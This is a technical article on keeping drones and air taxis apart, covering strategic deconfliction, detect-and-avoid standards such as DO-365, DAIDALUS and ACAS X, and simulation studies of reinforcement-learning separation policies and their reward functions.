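To compare plans, a computer turns each operational intent into a chain of blocks, each with a length, width, height, start time and end time. Two flights conflict if a block of one overlaps a block of the other in both space and time, so their routes may cross on the map as long as the aircraft use the crossing at different heights or times. Sacharny, Henderson and colleagues, in *FAA-NASA vs. Lane-Based Strategic Deconfliction*, quote the US rule that a drone flight should have no such overlap with any other known flight before it departs. However, operators can sometimes negotiate to share an overlap instead of replanning, as *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* explains.

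US drone operators use an ASTM standard to decide which flight has priority. Every flight intent has a priority level, and an operator may plan an emergency flight through a lower-priority intent, whose operator must then replan. If two flights have equal priority, the one already in the system normally keeps its plan and the operator of the later one replans.

Two providers might still see the same empty block at once and both book it. The discovery service prevents this by giving every stored intent a version code. A provider adding a flight must submit the current codes of all the intents in the area. If a competitor has booked something in the meantime, the codes no longer match and the service refuses the request. The provider then fetches the new intent and checks again.

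The weakness of the method is timing. Suppose a track consists of blocks of length *L*, aircraft fly at speed *v*, and each may be early or late by up to *δ*. The plan has to reserve each block for the crossing time plus the tolerance on both sides, so the highest possible flow is

*F* = 1/(*L*/*v* + 2*δ*).

With blocks 2 nautical miles long and a speed of 120 knots, the crossing takes one minute.

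| Timing tolerance | Time reserved per aircraft | Aircraft an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds | 1 min 20 s | 45 |
| 30 seconds | 2 min | 30 |
| 60 seconds | 3 min | 20 |
| 3 minutes | 7 min | 9 |

The one-minute tolerance from the Dallas air taxi simulation would allow 20 aircraft an hour, half of what the 3-mile radar minimum allows. The FAA likewise found that planning alone cannot support the traffic the industry wants, because the buffers for uncertainty grow too large.

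Air taxis will probably find it harder to keep to time than drones do. *Accommodating Operational Uncertainty* points out that passengers have to get off and on between flights, and that battery changes may add more variation. Airbus' *Accommodating operational uncertainty in UAM with strategic deconfliction* (2021) summarises simulations of flights between vertiports near three San Francisco Bay Area airports. Delays depended heavily on how often an aircraft that missed its slot had to fit back into the schedule. Delays were low without strategic deconfliction, which suggested that in-flight deconfliction alone might be enough. But the simulations didn't measure safety, so aircraft in those runs may have flown uncomfortably close together.

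### Results from shared drone airspace

The best operating record comes from the suburbs of Dallas, where the FAA has let competing drone delivery companies share airspace below 400 feet. According to *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026), Flytrex and Alphabet's Wing together made about 8,000 flights in overlapping areas around Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. Both were flying at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, Wing's base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Flytrex said the system had deconflicted every planned flight and there had been no airspace conflicts.

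"No conflicts" here appears to mean that no two accepted plans overlapped. Flytrex did not report measured distances between drones or how many plans would have clashed if nobody had compared them, so the figures don't show how much risk the system removed. If the claim also meant no collisions, 8,000 flights would rule out only collision rates above about 1 in 2,700 flights. Traffic over the two months was also light, averaging roughly 13 flights an hour at each site over a ten-hour day, though the daily number more than tripled from January to February.

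The national numbers are larger. CANSO's *Scaling up drone operations*, from the trade body for air traffic control organisations, reports that drone traffic management supported 500,000 US flights in the first five months of 2026, and that about 15 companies now offer about 5,000 flights a day. These figures show that competitors can exchange plans automatically every day without routing them through a government computer. Nobody had done this in commercial service in the United States until 2024.

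The evidence for a safety benefit comes from simulation. Airbus' *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation* describes research with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in which resolving conflicts before flight made simulated drone traffic safer. Any benefit depends heavily on how many operators take part, because both aircraft in a pair have to share their plans. If 90% of aircraft share their plans and aircraft mix at random, only 81% of pairs have any protection.

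### The argument over helicopters

Helicopters are the obvious non-participants. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported that Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter disagreed over planned versus in-flight deconfliction. Wing's general position is clear from the CANSO article, where its head of traffic management, Reinaldo Negron, said existing drones and services were ready for the commercial scale the industry envisions.

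That is more plausible for drones avoiding other drones than for drones avoiding helicopters. A delivery drone flies from a known base to a known address, and its operator can hold it on the ground for a minute with almost no disruption. A helicopter pilot on a medical or police flight may not know the route a minute ahead, and then there is no useful plan to compare with the drone's.

The two industries also disagree over who should give way. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight and, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position to yield to the drone. AIN's *Regulators Discuss Drone and Autonomous Aircraft Rules at Verticon Panel* (2026) reported about 4,000 comments on the proposal, of which 2,000 to 3,000 came from operators of helicopters, gliders, parachutes and ultralights. Pilots of low-flying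 crewed aircraft would have had to carry a transmitter or make their own plan for avoiding drones. "Zero people liked that idea," said Brandon Roberts, the FAA's head of rulemaking, who added that the agency was reconsidering it. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule, due on 7 December 2026, was still under White House review on 3 December. It also noted that Congress's audit office had found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

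Some companies want to fill those gaps with a tactical service for drones. Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* describes one of them, Skypuzzler, which is developing a "digital air traffic controller" and says that operations will need it once they outgrow today's fairly low density. Skypuzzler has a commercial interest in that claim, but the arithmetic of timing buffers supports it.

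### Closest approach and "well clear"

The simplest in-flight method assumes that both aircraft will keep flying straight at their present speeds. Let **s** be the other aircraft's position relative to one's own and **v** its relative velocity. The time to the closest point of approach, and the distance at that moment, are

*t* = −(**s** · **v**)/|**v**|² and *d* = |**s** + **v***t*|.

Suppose an air taxi is flying north at 120 knots, or 2 nautical miles a minute. Another at the same height is 3.2 nautical miles to the east and 2.8 to the north, flying west at the same speed. Relative to the first aircraft, the second moves 2 nautical miles west and 2 south each minute, so

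*t* = (3.2 × 2 + 2.8 × 2)/(2² + 2²) = 12/8 = 1.5 minutes.

In 90 seconds the second aircraft will be 0.2 nautical miles east and 0.2 nautical miles south of the first, about 1,720 feet away. The northbound aircraft crosses in front of the other.

Whether 1,720 feet is too close depends on the rule. Pilots must pass "well clear" of aircraft that have the right of way, but a drone can't judge by eye what that means, so RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, had to supply numbers. In its detect-and-avoid standard for larger drones, DO-365, two aircraft away from airports have lost well clear when all of these conditions hold:

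- their height difference is less than 450 feet;
- their predicted horizontal miss distance is less than 4,000 feet;
- they are already within 4,000 feet horizontally, or a measure called modified tau is below 35 seconds.

Modified tau estimates how soon the other aircraft will reach the 4,000-foot circle. With *r* for the present horizontal distance and *D* for 4,000 feet, it is

*τ* = (*r*² − *D*²)/(−**s** · **v**).

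The time condition requires more distance in fast encounters than in slow ones. In the example, the two air taxis stop being well clear after 51 seconds, when *τ* falls to 35 seconds and they are still 1.9 nautical miles apart.

| Situation | Horizontal distance | Height difference | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Larger drones away from airports | 4,000 feet | 450 feet | 35 seconds |
| Same, when the other aircraft sends no position signal | 2,200 feet | 450 feet | None |
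| Larger drones near airports | 1,500 feet | 450 feet | None |
| Small drones (ASTM) | 2,000 feet | 250 feet | None |

By the airport definition, the two air taxis in the example never lose well clear at all.

### DAIDALUS

NASA's DAIDALUS software uses this geometry to check whether each available heading, speed, climb rate and height would lead to a loss of well clear with any detected aircraft. It marks the ranges that would do so as bands on the remote pilot's display. If every choice would lead to a loss of well clear, it looks for the ones that regain well clear soonest. The Austrian review *Conflict Detection, Resolution, and Collision Avoidance for Decentralized UAV Autonomy* (2026) describes DAIDALUS as a reference implementation for DO-365.

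Ignoring turning time, the northbound air taxi's forbidden headings run from about 10 degrees left to 25 degrees right. The westbound aircraft is on the right and has the right of way, so the northbound one should turn right by about 26 degrees and pass behind it, even though turning 10 degrees left would be a smaller change. Under the standard, the pilot typically gets a first alert calling for action 55 seconds before the loss of well clear, and an urgent one at 25 seconds.

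NASA's researchers wrote the core algorithms in PVS, a system for machine-checked mathematics, and proved properties of them. For aircraft flying straight, the detection algorithm predicts every loss of well clear and makes no false predictions. Two aircraft with the same data also get the same result. The proofs cover every possible position and speed, which simulation could not do.

The proofs cover the mathematics. NASA checked the C++ and Java programs by running them and the proved version on the same test cases, which is strong evidence but not proof. The algorithm also can't correct a bad radar track, and its assumption of straight flight fails whenever an aircraft turns. The Austrian review, citing a US research alliance, adds that performance against aircraft that don't broadcast often depends mostly on the sensors' range, field of view and number of false tracks.

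### How engineers build the ACAS X table

DAIDALUS shows which manoeuvres are safe if other aircraft hold their course and speed. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA has sponsored since the late 2000s, accounts for possible changes in their motion. It is meant to succeed TCAS II, the equipment on today's airliners, whose hand-written rules had become hard to revise because a fix for one kind of encounter could make another worse.

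The designers first describe an encounter with a few numbers. In the airliner version, these are the height difference, the climb rates of both aircraft, the time until they are horizontally close, and the instruction the pilot is already following. A probabilistic model then gives the chance of each possible situation one second later, since the other aircraft may level off or start to climb, and the pilot may take several seconds to respond.

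Next, the designers assign a penalty to each outcome. A near mid-air collision has by far the largest. An alert has a small penalty, because unnecessary alerts disrupt traffic and lead pilots to distrust the system. Reversing an earlier instruction also carries a penalty.

A method called dynamic programming does the rest, starting from the end. At the moment of closest approach, the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 if they aren't. One second earlier, the computer takes every possible situation and every possible instruction, and averages the costs of what might follow, weighted by their probabilities. It adds the cost of the instruction itself and keeps the cheapest choice. Then it steps back another second and repeats. If *J*ₖ(*x*) is the lowest expected cost in situation *x* with *k* seconds left,

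*J*ₖ(*x*) = the minimum over instructions *a* of [*c*(*x*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) *J*ₖ₋₁(*x*′)],

where *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of moving to situation *x*′, and the sum runs over all such situations.

In an illustrative example, a near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. At first, waiting another second leaves a 0.5% risk of a near mid-air collision, and climbing immediately leaves a 0.1% risk. The expected penalty is 0.005 for waiting and 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 for climbing, so the system issues no alert. A few seconds later, the risks are 3% and 0.2%. The expected penalty is now 0.03 for waiting and 0.012 for climbing, so the system orders a climb. A higher penalty for alerts would make them fewer and later.

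All of this happens on the ground, before anyone installs the equipment. In flight, the system estimates the current situation about once a second, looks up the penalty for each instruction in the finished table, interpolating between entries, and issues the instruction with the lowest penalty.

### Versions for different aircraft

| Version | Aircraft | Manoeuvres and purpose | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
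| ACAS Xa | Airliners | Climb or descend, as a last resort | Published 2018 |
| ACAS Xu | Larger uncrewed aircraft | Also turns; covers both staying well clear and last-resort avoidance | Published 2020 |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | As Xu, with smaller distances and more kinds of surveillance | Published 2022 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and probably air taxis | Suited to rotorcraft performance | In draft |

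The last of these matters most for air taxis and is the least finished. Its standard was still a draft in early 2026, and manufacturers have no settled requirements to certify equipment against until RTCA publishes a final version. TCAS II, the older airliner equipment, is a poor substitute. Autonomy Global's *Safety on the Edge of the New Airspace* explains that it assumes the speeds and climb rates of large transport aircraft and needs a large, heavy antenna.

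### Examining the table before use

A computer produced the ACAS X table, and no engineer specified when it should order a climb. People can still inspect it because it is finite and every entry has a known meaning. Engineers can plot the instructions as a coloured map of height against time and look for odd patches. They can search the whole table for entries that break a stated rule, trace any they find to the model or the penalties, correct those and recompute the table. They also run the table through many simulated encounters based on recorded radar tracks. These encounters are more varied than those in the simple model used to compute the table.

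A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins laboratory worked out mathematically which instructions are safe in which geometries, under stated assumptions about how pilots respond, and compared the results with a development version of the table. In some situations the table's instruction was not among those proven safe. Designers can then examine those situations. The table isn't always wrong in them, since it accepts a small risk in rare cases to reduce alerts in common ones.

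Inspecting the table cannot show whether the model it was optimised for describes real pilots accurately, or what happens when the position estimate is poor. The table for uncrewed aircraft also takes up about 2 gigabytes, a practical problem that led researchers to train small neural networks to imitate it, and these networks are much harder to inspect.

### Rules and tables in a dense corridor

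The published distances are too large for closely spaced traffic. At the spacing that would carry 240 aircraft an hour, each follows the next by half a nautical mile (3,038 feet). Under DO-365's 4,000-foot definition, they would never be well clear of each other, even if all flew perfectly. Opposing traffic on parallel routes half a mile apart would trigger a nuisance alert at every pass, and a supervisor who gets one every minute will soon start to ignore them.

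The 1,500-foot definition would prevent most of these alerts but leave less time to respond when something goes wrong. Two aircraft closing at 240 knots would close a 1,500-foot gap in under four seconds.

Avoidance manoeuvres also tend to take aircraft out of the corridor. If the northbound air taxi in the example starts from the centreline and turns right by 26 degrees at 3 degrees a second, it crosses the edge of a 600-metre-wide corridor after about 15 seconds. If it holds that heading until the closest approach, it ends up about a nautical mile off its route. A climb has the same drawback where tracks are stacked, because an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains 500 feet in 20 seconds. DAIDALUS and ACAS X treat the surrounding air as free to use, so SkyGrid lists staying inside the airspace and rejoining the route as additions to existing detect-and-avoid logic.

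The air taxi could stay on its track by slowing down. To pass behind the westbound aircraft with 4,000 feet to spare, it would have to slow at once from 120 to about 76 knots. An aircraft half a nautical mile behind it, still flying at 120 knots, would reach it in 41 seconds. Resolving the first conflict would thus create another, called a secondary conflict. The following aircraft would have to slow down too, and so would the one behind it.

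If each manoeuvre creates *k* new conflicts on average, and *k* is less than 1, a single conflict leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) conflicts in total, including the first. That total is 1.25 at *k* = 0.2, 2 at *k* = 0.5 and 10 at *k* = 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, the chain no longer reliably dies out. Since *k* rises with the number of neighbours, a method can perform very well in tests at moderate density and fail suddenly when traffic increases.

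Neither DAIDALUS nor ACAS X handles encounters with several aircraft well. DAIDALUS checks its bands against all detected traffic, so it won't recommend a turn into a third aircraft it has detected, but in dense traffic the bands spread until they leave no free heading. It also doesn't plan how the neighbouring aircraft should move in response. ACAS X computes its table for one pair of aircraft at a time. If it takes four numbers to describe an intruder and the table holds 20 values of each, including a second intruder would make the table 160,000 times larger. The system therefore looks up each intruder separately and combines the results, which can miss a sequence of small moves that would have worked for all the aircraft. Researchers are interested in learned policies largely because a neural network can take in many neighbours at once without storing an entry for every arrangement of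 them.

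## Training a learned algorithm to separate traffic

A learned policy relies on a neural network, which is a formula with at least tens of thousands of adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning sets these numbers through trial and error. In dense traffic, all the aircraft manoeuvre at once and the best move for one depends on the others, so the method is called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

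Marc Brittain and Peng Wei started this line of work in 2018 with a program that resolved conflicts and reduced delay for aircraft heading to a metering point. In 2019 they had each aircraft make its own decisions, and by 2021 they and a colleague had added a mechanism called attention, which most current versions use. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden trace this history and extend the method to air taxis over New York.

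### What the policy observes and controls

Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, trained the delivery drones of two imaginary companies to share airspace over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Every three seconds, the policy receives a drone's speed, heading, acceleration and distance to its next waypoint. It also receives the speed, heading and acceleration of each neighbour within sensing range, and its distance from the drone. To keep the task simple, the policy ignores neighbours that will reach the next merge or crossing after the drone does. It then slows the drone, holds its speed or speeds it up.

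Aziz and Wei's policy also changed only speed, in steps of 5 knots once a second (*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, 2026, presented at the SESAR Innovation Days in 2025). Murthy, Gao and colleagues had their policy move air taxis between five cruising heights (*Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, 2025). Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan let theirs set any turn rate and acceleration within the aircraft's limits (*Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, 2026).

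The controls available to a policy determine which conflicts it can resolve. Changing speed keeps an aircraft on its track, which suits a corridor, but it can't separate two aircraft meeting head-on. When Aziz and Wei chose routes at random, some arrangements had no solution unless every aircraft hovered.

How neighbouring aircraft are represented in the policy's input also matters. Aziz and Wei used each neighbour's distance, bearing and closing speed relative to the aircraft being controlled, so a merge gives the network the same input whether the traffic is flying north or east. Aloor and colleagues did something similar with positions in a corridor, which let them train the policy in one corridor and use it in others with different directions and layouts.

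Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of an aircraft's future rewards with later ones counting less:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*ₖ is the reward *k* steps ahead and *γ* is a discount factor below 1. Aziz and Wei used 0.99 with one-second steps, so a penalty one minute ahead counts for 55% of its full value and a penalty five minutes ahead for only 5%. This discounting gives a policy little reward for acting early, so somebody still has to plan the traffic before departure.

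### One policy for every aircraft

The network has two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each manoeuvre, and the critic predicts the return. After a simulated run, the training program compares the return that followed each manoeuvre with the critic's prediction. It then makes the manoeuvre more likely in similar situations if the return was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower.

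Large adjustments can ruin a policy that was working, so all of these teams except Brittain and colleagues, who used a different algorithm, limited them with a method called proximal policy optimisation or a close relative of it. The program maximises the average of

the smaller of *qA* and clip(*q*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*,

where *q* is a manoeuvre's new probability divided by its old one, *A* is how much better than predicted it turned out, and "clip" holds *q* between the two limits. Suppose that slowing down had a probability of 30% and worked well. With *ε* = 0.2, the program gains nothing by raising the probability beyond 36% in that update.

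All aircraft in a fleet contribute training data to the same network. In the Frisco simulation, each run has 20 drones and about 240 decision steps, so 2,500 runs yield up to 12 million decisions to learn from. Each training took a little over seven hours on one graphics card. Afterwards, every drone carries a copy of its fleet's policy and acts only on what it observes itself. This is usually called centralised training with decentralised execution.

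A fault in the policy affects every aircraft that uses it. Two aircraft that reach a merge together at the same speed may also give the network nearly identical inputs, and both may slow down. Aziz and Wei's aircraft could hover indefinitely, so to guard against such deadlocks, their simulator removed any aircraft that ran more than 20 minutes late.

### Attention

A standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, but the number of neighbouring aircraft keeps changing. Early versions built for ten aircraft could not handle an eleventh. Attention removes that limit by turning any number of neighbours into one summary of fixed size.

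The network first encodes each neighbour as a list of numbers and computes a relevance score *u* for it, using the aircraft's own state. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ)/Σ exp(*u*ⱼ).

The summary is the weighted average of the neighbours' encodings. Three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding a fourth with a score of 0 changes the weights to about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Training sets the numbers behind the scores, so nobody specifies which neighbours matter. *Conflict Detection, Resolution, and Collision Avoidance for Decentralized UAV Autonomy* compares this to conventional systems' threat-ranking step, which can switch rapidly between intruders in dense traffic.

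Simple averaging loses some information. For example, two identical neighbours produce the same summary as one, although two may be harder to avoid. Aziz and Wei used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which also compares the neighbours with each other before producing the summary.

### A reward function and one encounter

Sharifi and colleagues published every weight in their reward function. At each three-second step, a drone receives the sum of these terms:

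- −1 if another drone is within 100 metres, after which the simulator removes both;
- −0.1 × (500 − *d*)/400 if the distance *d* is between 100 and 500 metres;
- −0.0001 for the passing of time, and −1 if the flight reaches 18 minutes;
- −0.0001 for changing speed, and −0.00001 for choosing a different action from last time;
- −0.001 for flying close to the minimum speed, or −0.0001 for flying close to the maximum;
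- +0.1 on arrival.

Suppose a drone is following another at a distance of 300 metres, both fly at 25 metres a second, and four minutes (80 steps) remain. If the follower holds its speed, each step costs 0.1 × 200/400 = 0.05 for separation and 0.0001 for time. It could instead slow by 5 metres a second until the gap exceeds 500 metres, which takes 42 seconds. A third possibility is to accelerate to 40 metres a second and run into the leader's 100-metre zone after 18 seconds. Without discounting, the totals are:

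| What the follower does | Separation terms | All other terms | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slows down, then resumes its speed | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.22 |
| Speeds up into a near mid-air collision | −1.37 | 0.00 | −1.37 |
| Keeps its speed and stays at 300 metres | −4.00 | +0.09 | −3.91 |

Slowing down scores best, as it should. But a near collision scores better than following at a steady 300 metres, because a drone loses 1 point once for the near collision and 1 point every minute for following. A discount factor of 0.99 per step does not change this order. The drones in this experiment could slow down, so the fault may never have affected training, but it could matter if something kept a drone from slowing. A reader could easily miss the fault in the formula. Raising the collision penalty would correct it, and Aziz and Wei set theirs at 100.

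The reward also deducts only 0.002 for a minute of delay, but 0.05 for a single step at 300 metres, as much as for 25 minutes of delay. One would expect a policy trained on this reward to fly slowly, and it did. When both companies had the same drones, flights took about 7.5 minutes under learned policies and 5 minutes when both companies used a rule-based method.

### Results in simulation

| Experiment | Airspace and number of aircraft | Baseline | Result |
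|---|---|---|---|
| Aloor and Balakrishnan | One to three corridors, 3 to 10 aircraft | None | Closer than 300 metres for 1% to 17% of the time |
| Aloor and colleagues | Networks of 3 to 18 corridors, 10 to 40 aircraft | Theoretical maximum flow | Closer than 150 metres for 0.5% to 5.8% of the time |
| Sharifi and colleagues | Four drone routes over Frisco, 20 drones | Rule-based method | 0.22 approaches within 100 metres per run, against 0.77 |
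| Murthy and colleagues | Ten vertiports in South Austin, 136 aircraft | Taking turns at crossings | 4.3 losses of separation (150 metres) per run, against none |
| Aziz and Wei | Sector with a 30-nautical-mile radius, up to 20 aircraft | Earlier attention network | 0.002 near mid-air collisions per run, against 0.027 |

The two corridor papers, both from June 2026, test whether aircraft can form orderly streams without a central coordinator. Aloor and Balakrishnan trained their algorithm with three aircraft at a time, and breaches became much more common with ten. The paper's text links the 17% figure to the forked route, but its results table gives 17% for two successive corridors and 12% for the fork. With ten aircraft in one corridor or in two successive ones, breaches of the 300-metre minimum averaged 97 metres. No aircraft collided.

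Aloor and colleagues trained the policy with five aircraft in a single corridor, then tested it on larger networks without retraining. In the largest, with 18 corridors and 40 aircraft, 97% of aircraft completed their routes and flew about 8% farther than the shortest path. Flow peaked at 14 aircraft a minute, against a theoretical maximum of 15. The policy performed worst on two merges in succession, where the share of time in breach of separation reached 5.8%. With 40 aircraft, only 88% finished that layout, partly because some strayed far off their route to keep their distance from others.

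These results show that a policy can carry over to much heavier traffic than it was trained on. The improvement over the single-corridor paper is harder to judge because the later experiment also halved the minimum distance. Average speed stayed above 168 knots in every network, close to the 175-knot limit, so the policy seldom slowed aircraft to make room. Aloor and colleagues present the policy as a way to shape traffic flow, with a separate tactical system to handle the remaining breaches. They did not compare it with a rule-based method.

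In the Frisco experiment, drones using the learned policies had 71% fewer near mid-air collisions than drones following the rules when one company's drones were faster than the other's, and 43% fewer when both companies had the same drones. Flights under the learned policies also took longer, which makes the reductions less impressive, because drones following the rules might also have had fewer near collisions if they had flown more slowly.

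Murthy and colleagues asked whether one policy could manage both noise and separation. Flying higher reduces noise on the ground, and spreading aircraft across several heights reduces conflicts. The two aims were compatible when noise had a small weight in the reward. The aircraft flew high, descended to avoid a conflict and then climbed again. Once noise made up 20% or more of the reward, they stayed at 3,000 feet even when conflicts persisted there, and losses of separation rose.

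The learned policy compares less favorably with a simple rule under which streams of traffic take turns at each crossing while other aircraft hover outside, so losses of separation cannot occur. The policy saved about 50 seconds per flight and lowered average noise by less than 1 decibel, but had 4.3 losses of separation per run. It also ordered more than ten climbs per aircraft, against one or two under the rule. At 500 feet each, that is over 5,000 feet of climbing within a band only 2,000 feet deep, which passengers would notice. Under the rule, however, aircraft hovered for an average of 93 seconds, which by the paper's energy model uses about one and a half times the energy of a vertical take-off and landing.

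Aziz and Wei had the lowest rate of near mid-air collisions. They trained a single-layer transformer on two crossing routes and tested it on layouts not used in training. Where three routes merged before a crossing, the transformer had no near mid-air collisions, and aircraft spent 83% less time within 5 nautical miles of each other than with the earlier attention network. On random routes, the transformer did slightly worse than the older network on time spent too close.

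*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared learned policies with a geometric method that pushes aircraft apart when their predicted paths come too close. The learned policies had consistently fewer losses of separation. Encouragingly for corridors, they mostly changed speed and stayed on course, although they could also turn.

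*Hybrid Transformer Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Unpiloted Aerial Vehicle Coordination* (2025) reports that more drones reached their destinations through air corridors than with two other methods. Aloor and Balakrishnan point out that the paper does not consider the separation between aircraft passing through the corridor, so its arrival rates are weak evidence of safety.

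### The distance to an aviation safety target

None of these experiments reports losses of separation per flight hour, but rough rates can be calculated from the flight times. A run over Frisco contains about 2.7 flight hours, so 0.22 near mid-air collisions per run is one every 12 flight hours. A run over South Austin contains about 22 flight hours, which works out to one loss of separation every five flight hours. If an average run in Aziz and Wei's tests had nine aircraft flying for half an hour each, the tests had one near mid-air collision in very roughly 2,500 flight hours. In the 18-corridor network, aircraft were too close together for two to two and a half minutes of every hour they spent in corridors.

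ICAO's usual target allows one fatal collision in 200 million flight hours for each dimension. Rates of near mid-air collisions are not directly comparable with this target, because many close approaches would end without a collision. But even if only one near mid-air collision in a thousand became a real one, which is an optimistic assumption for aircraft at the same height, the Frisco drones would collide once every 12,000 flight hours, about 16,000 times as often as the target allows. Aziz and Wei's aircraft would collide about 80 times as often as it allows. A regulator might accept a higher rate for delivery drones, because they carry nobody, but not for air taxis.

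The simulations are harsher than a planned corridor would be. All 20 Frisco drones started within 50 seconds of each other, and nobody had adjusted their departure times to avoid conflicts. The share of dangerous encounters that a policy fails to resolve is therefore a fairer measure. In 2024 Brittain and colleagues reported a risk ratio of 0.05 over New York when at least 95% of aircraft carried the policy, meaning that 1 in 20 near mid-air collisions remained. In the earlier illustration with 0.1 conflicts per flight hour, the tactical layer could miss at most 1 conflict in 20 million, a rate about a million times lower. A missed conflict is not quite the same as a near mid-air collision, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

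### Which fleet the outcome favours

Companies will probably not share their policies, so Sharifi and colleagues trained each fleet separately. They based the faster drone on Wing's Hummingbird, with a top speed of 45 metres a second, and gave it a sensing range of 1,000 metres. The slower one, based on Amazon's MK30, could fly at up to 30 metres a second and sense 750 metres. Both fleets flew routes of about 10.3 kilometres. They measured fairness as the shorter average flight time divided by the longer, so 100% would mean both fleets had the same average flight time.

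With learned policies, flights averaged 7.2 minutes for the faster fleet and 8.9 for the slower one, a fairness of 81%. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that this outcome discriminates against the weaker fleet, but most of the gap comes from the drones' different top speeds. At top speed with no traffic, the flights would take 3.8 and 5.7 minutes, a fairness of only 67%, so traffic added 3.4 minutes for the faster fleet and 3.2 for the slower one. Two rule-based fleets with the same drones had a fairness of 82%, almost the same as with learned policies. This measure therefore doesn't show that the slower fleet gave way more often.

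The test with identical drones is more worrying. When one company used a learned policy and the other used rules, the rule-based fleet finished in 5.0 minutes and the learned one in 5.5. The rules stayed fixed during training while the learned policy adjusted to them, so the learned fleet ended up with the delay. A company could exploit this by flying software that rarely gives way and leaving its competitors' policies to adapt. Shared right-of-way rules would limit that if somebody checked whether each fleet followed them.

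The mixed pairing, of a learned fleet with a rule-based one, was also the safest. With unequal drones, it had 0.006 near mid-air collisions per run, compared with 0.22 for two learned fleets. This is probably because a neighbour with fixed rules is easier to predict than one that is still learning. When both fleets were learned, about three-quarters of the near mid-air collisions were between drones from different companies, partly because each merge brought the two companies' routes together.

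### The case for learning and the case against

The 18-corridor test supports the best argument for learning, which is that it can handle dense traffic without a written rule for each arrangement. The test also produced a useful manoeuvre that nobody had programmed. Faster aircraft waited until they were between corridors to overtake slower ones, which kept them inside the boundaries. A designer could have written rules for this behaviour, but would first have had to think of it.

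Learning also makes it easy to add objectives. Murthy and colleagues combined noise, energy and separation in a weighted sum. A city could in principle train a quieter policy by changing one weight, though their results show that this also changes how often aircraft get too close.

A learned algorithm computes faster than methods that search for a joint plan, but geometric rules are just as quick. Twenty aircraft with three choices each have about 3.5 billion combinations of moves, and a program that searched them all would be too slow. A trained network the size of the Frisco one needs only some tens of thousands of multiplications to choose a manoeuvre.

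A network without readable rules is hard to correct. An engineer can fix a faulty line in a written rule but has to retrain a network, and retraining may change its behaviour in situations where it previously worked.

A policy also depends on the simulator it was trained in. Aloor and colleagues simulated flight at a single height without wind, failures or gaps in communication, and Aziz and Wei assumed that every position report was correct. Three of the five experiments in the table used the same open-source simulator, BlueSky, so an unrealistic assumption in it could affect all three. Varying the traffic during training helps a policy handle new schedules. When Murthy and colleagues trained for separation alone on ten or more randomly varied schedules, the policy did about as well on new schedules as on the ones it had trained on. But the new schedules came from the same generator, so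 the experiment did not test whether the generated traffic resembles a real city's.

The weakness most specific to this approach is the reward, because a policy may raise its score in ways its designers did not intend. These experiments contain several hints of this. Brittain and colleagues applied a small penalty at every step to discourage hovering, since flying slowly reduces separation penalties. Aziz and Wei's three-layer network kept closest to the desired speeds but had the most near mid-air collisions of the networks they tested. They suggest it may have over-optimised the speed reward, which is available at almost every step, and given too little weight to the rarer conflict penalties. They also offer a more ordinary explanation, that a larger network needed more training.

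A policy's performance can also depend on how other aircraft are equipped. The newer algorithm that Brittain and colleagues tested beat its predecessor when most aircraft carried it, but did worse when a quarter or more had no separation software. The first operators will face this kind of mixed traffic. The Austrian review calls the simulation evidence for learned collision avoidance "indicative rather than conclusive", which also fairly describes the evidence for separation.

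### Letting separate code check the proposal

A design can use a learned algorithm to propose manoeuvres and conventional code to check them. The code predicts the aircraft's paths and rejects any manoeuvre that would lead to a conflict. This works because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. For 20 aircraft, the code compares 190 pairs of predicted paths instead of searching billions of combinations.

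SkyGrid's *The Case for Modular CDR* describes such a system for conflict detection and resolution (CDR). One module forecasts the paths of all aircraft and flags conflicts or overloaded vertiports. It passes each problem to a strategic or a tactical planner, depending on the time available. A last layer, for conflicts only seconds away, would use preset rules and tables, but SkyGrid has not yet built it separately. Continuous cross-checks are meant to stop the layers from sending an aircraft contradictory instructions.

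The company tested the system on a simulated network linking New York's three main airports and Teterboro. In one case, eight aircraft competed for a vertiport and a corridor that could each take three. The strategic planner removed all 52 capacity violations with two delays and one new route. In another, converging aircraft would have passed 190 metres apart without intervention. The tactical planner kept them about 2,000 metres apart, compared with about 1,000 metres for a system that reacted without forecasting. These are a few chosen cases with little traffic, so they show that the parts work together but not how often the system would fail.

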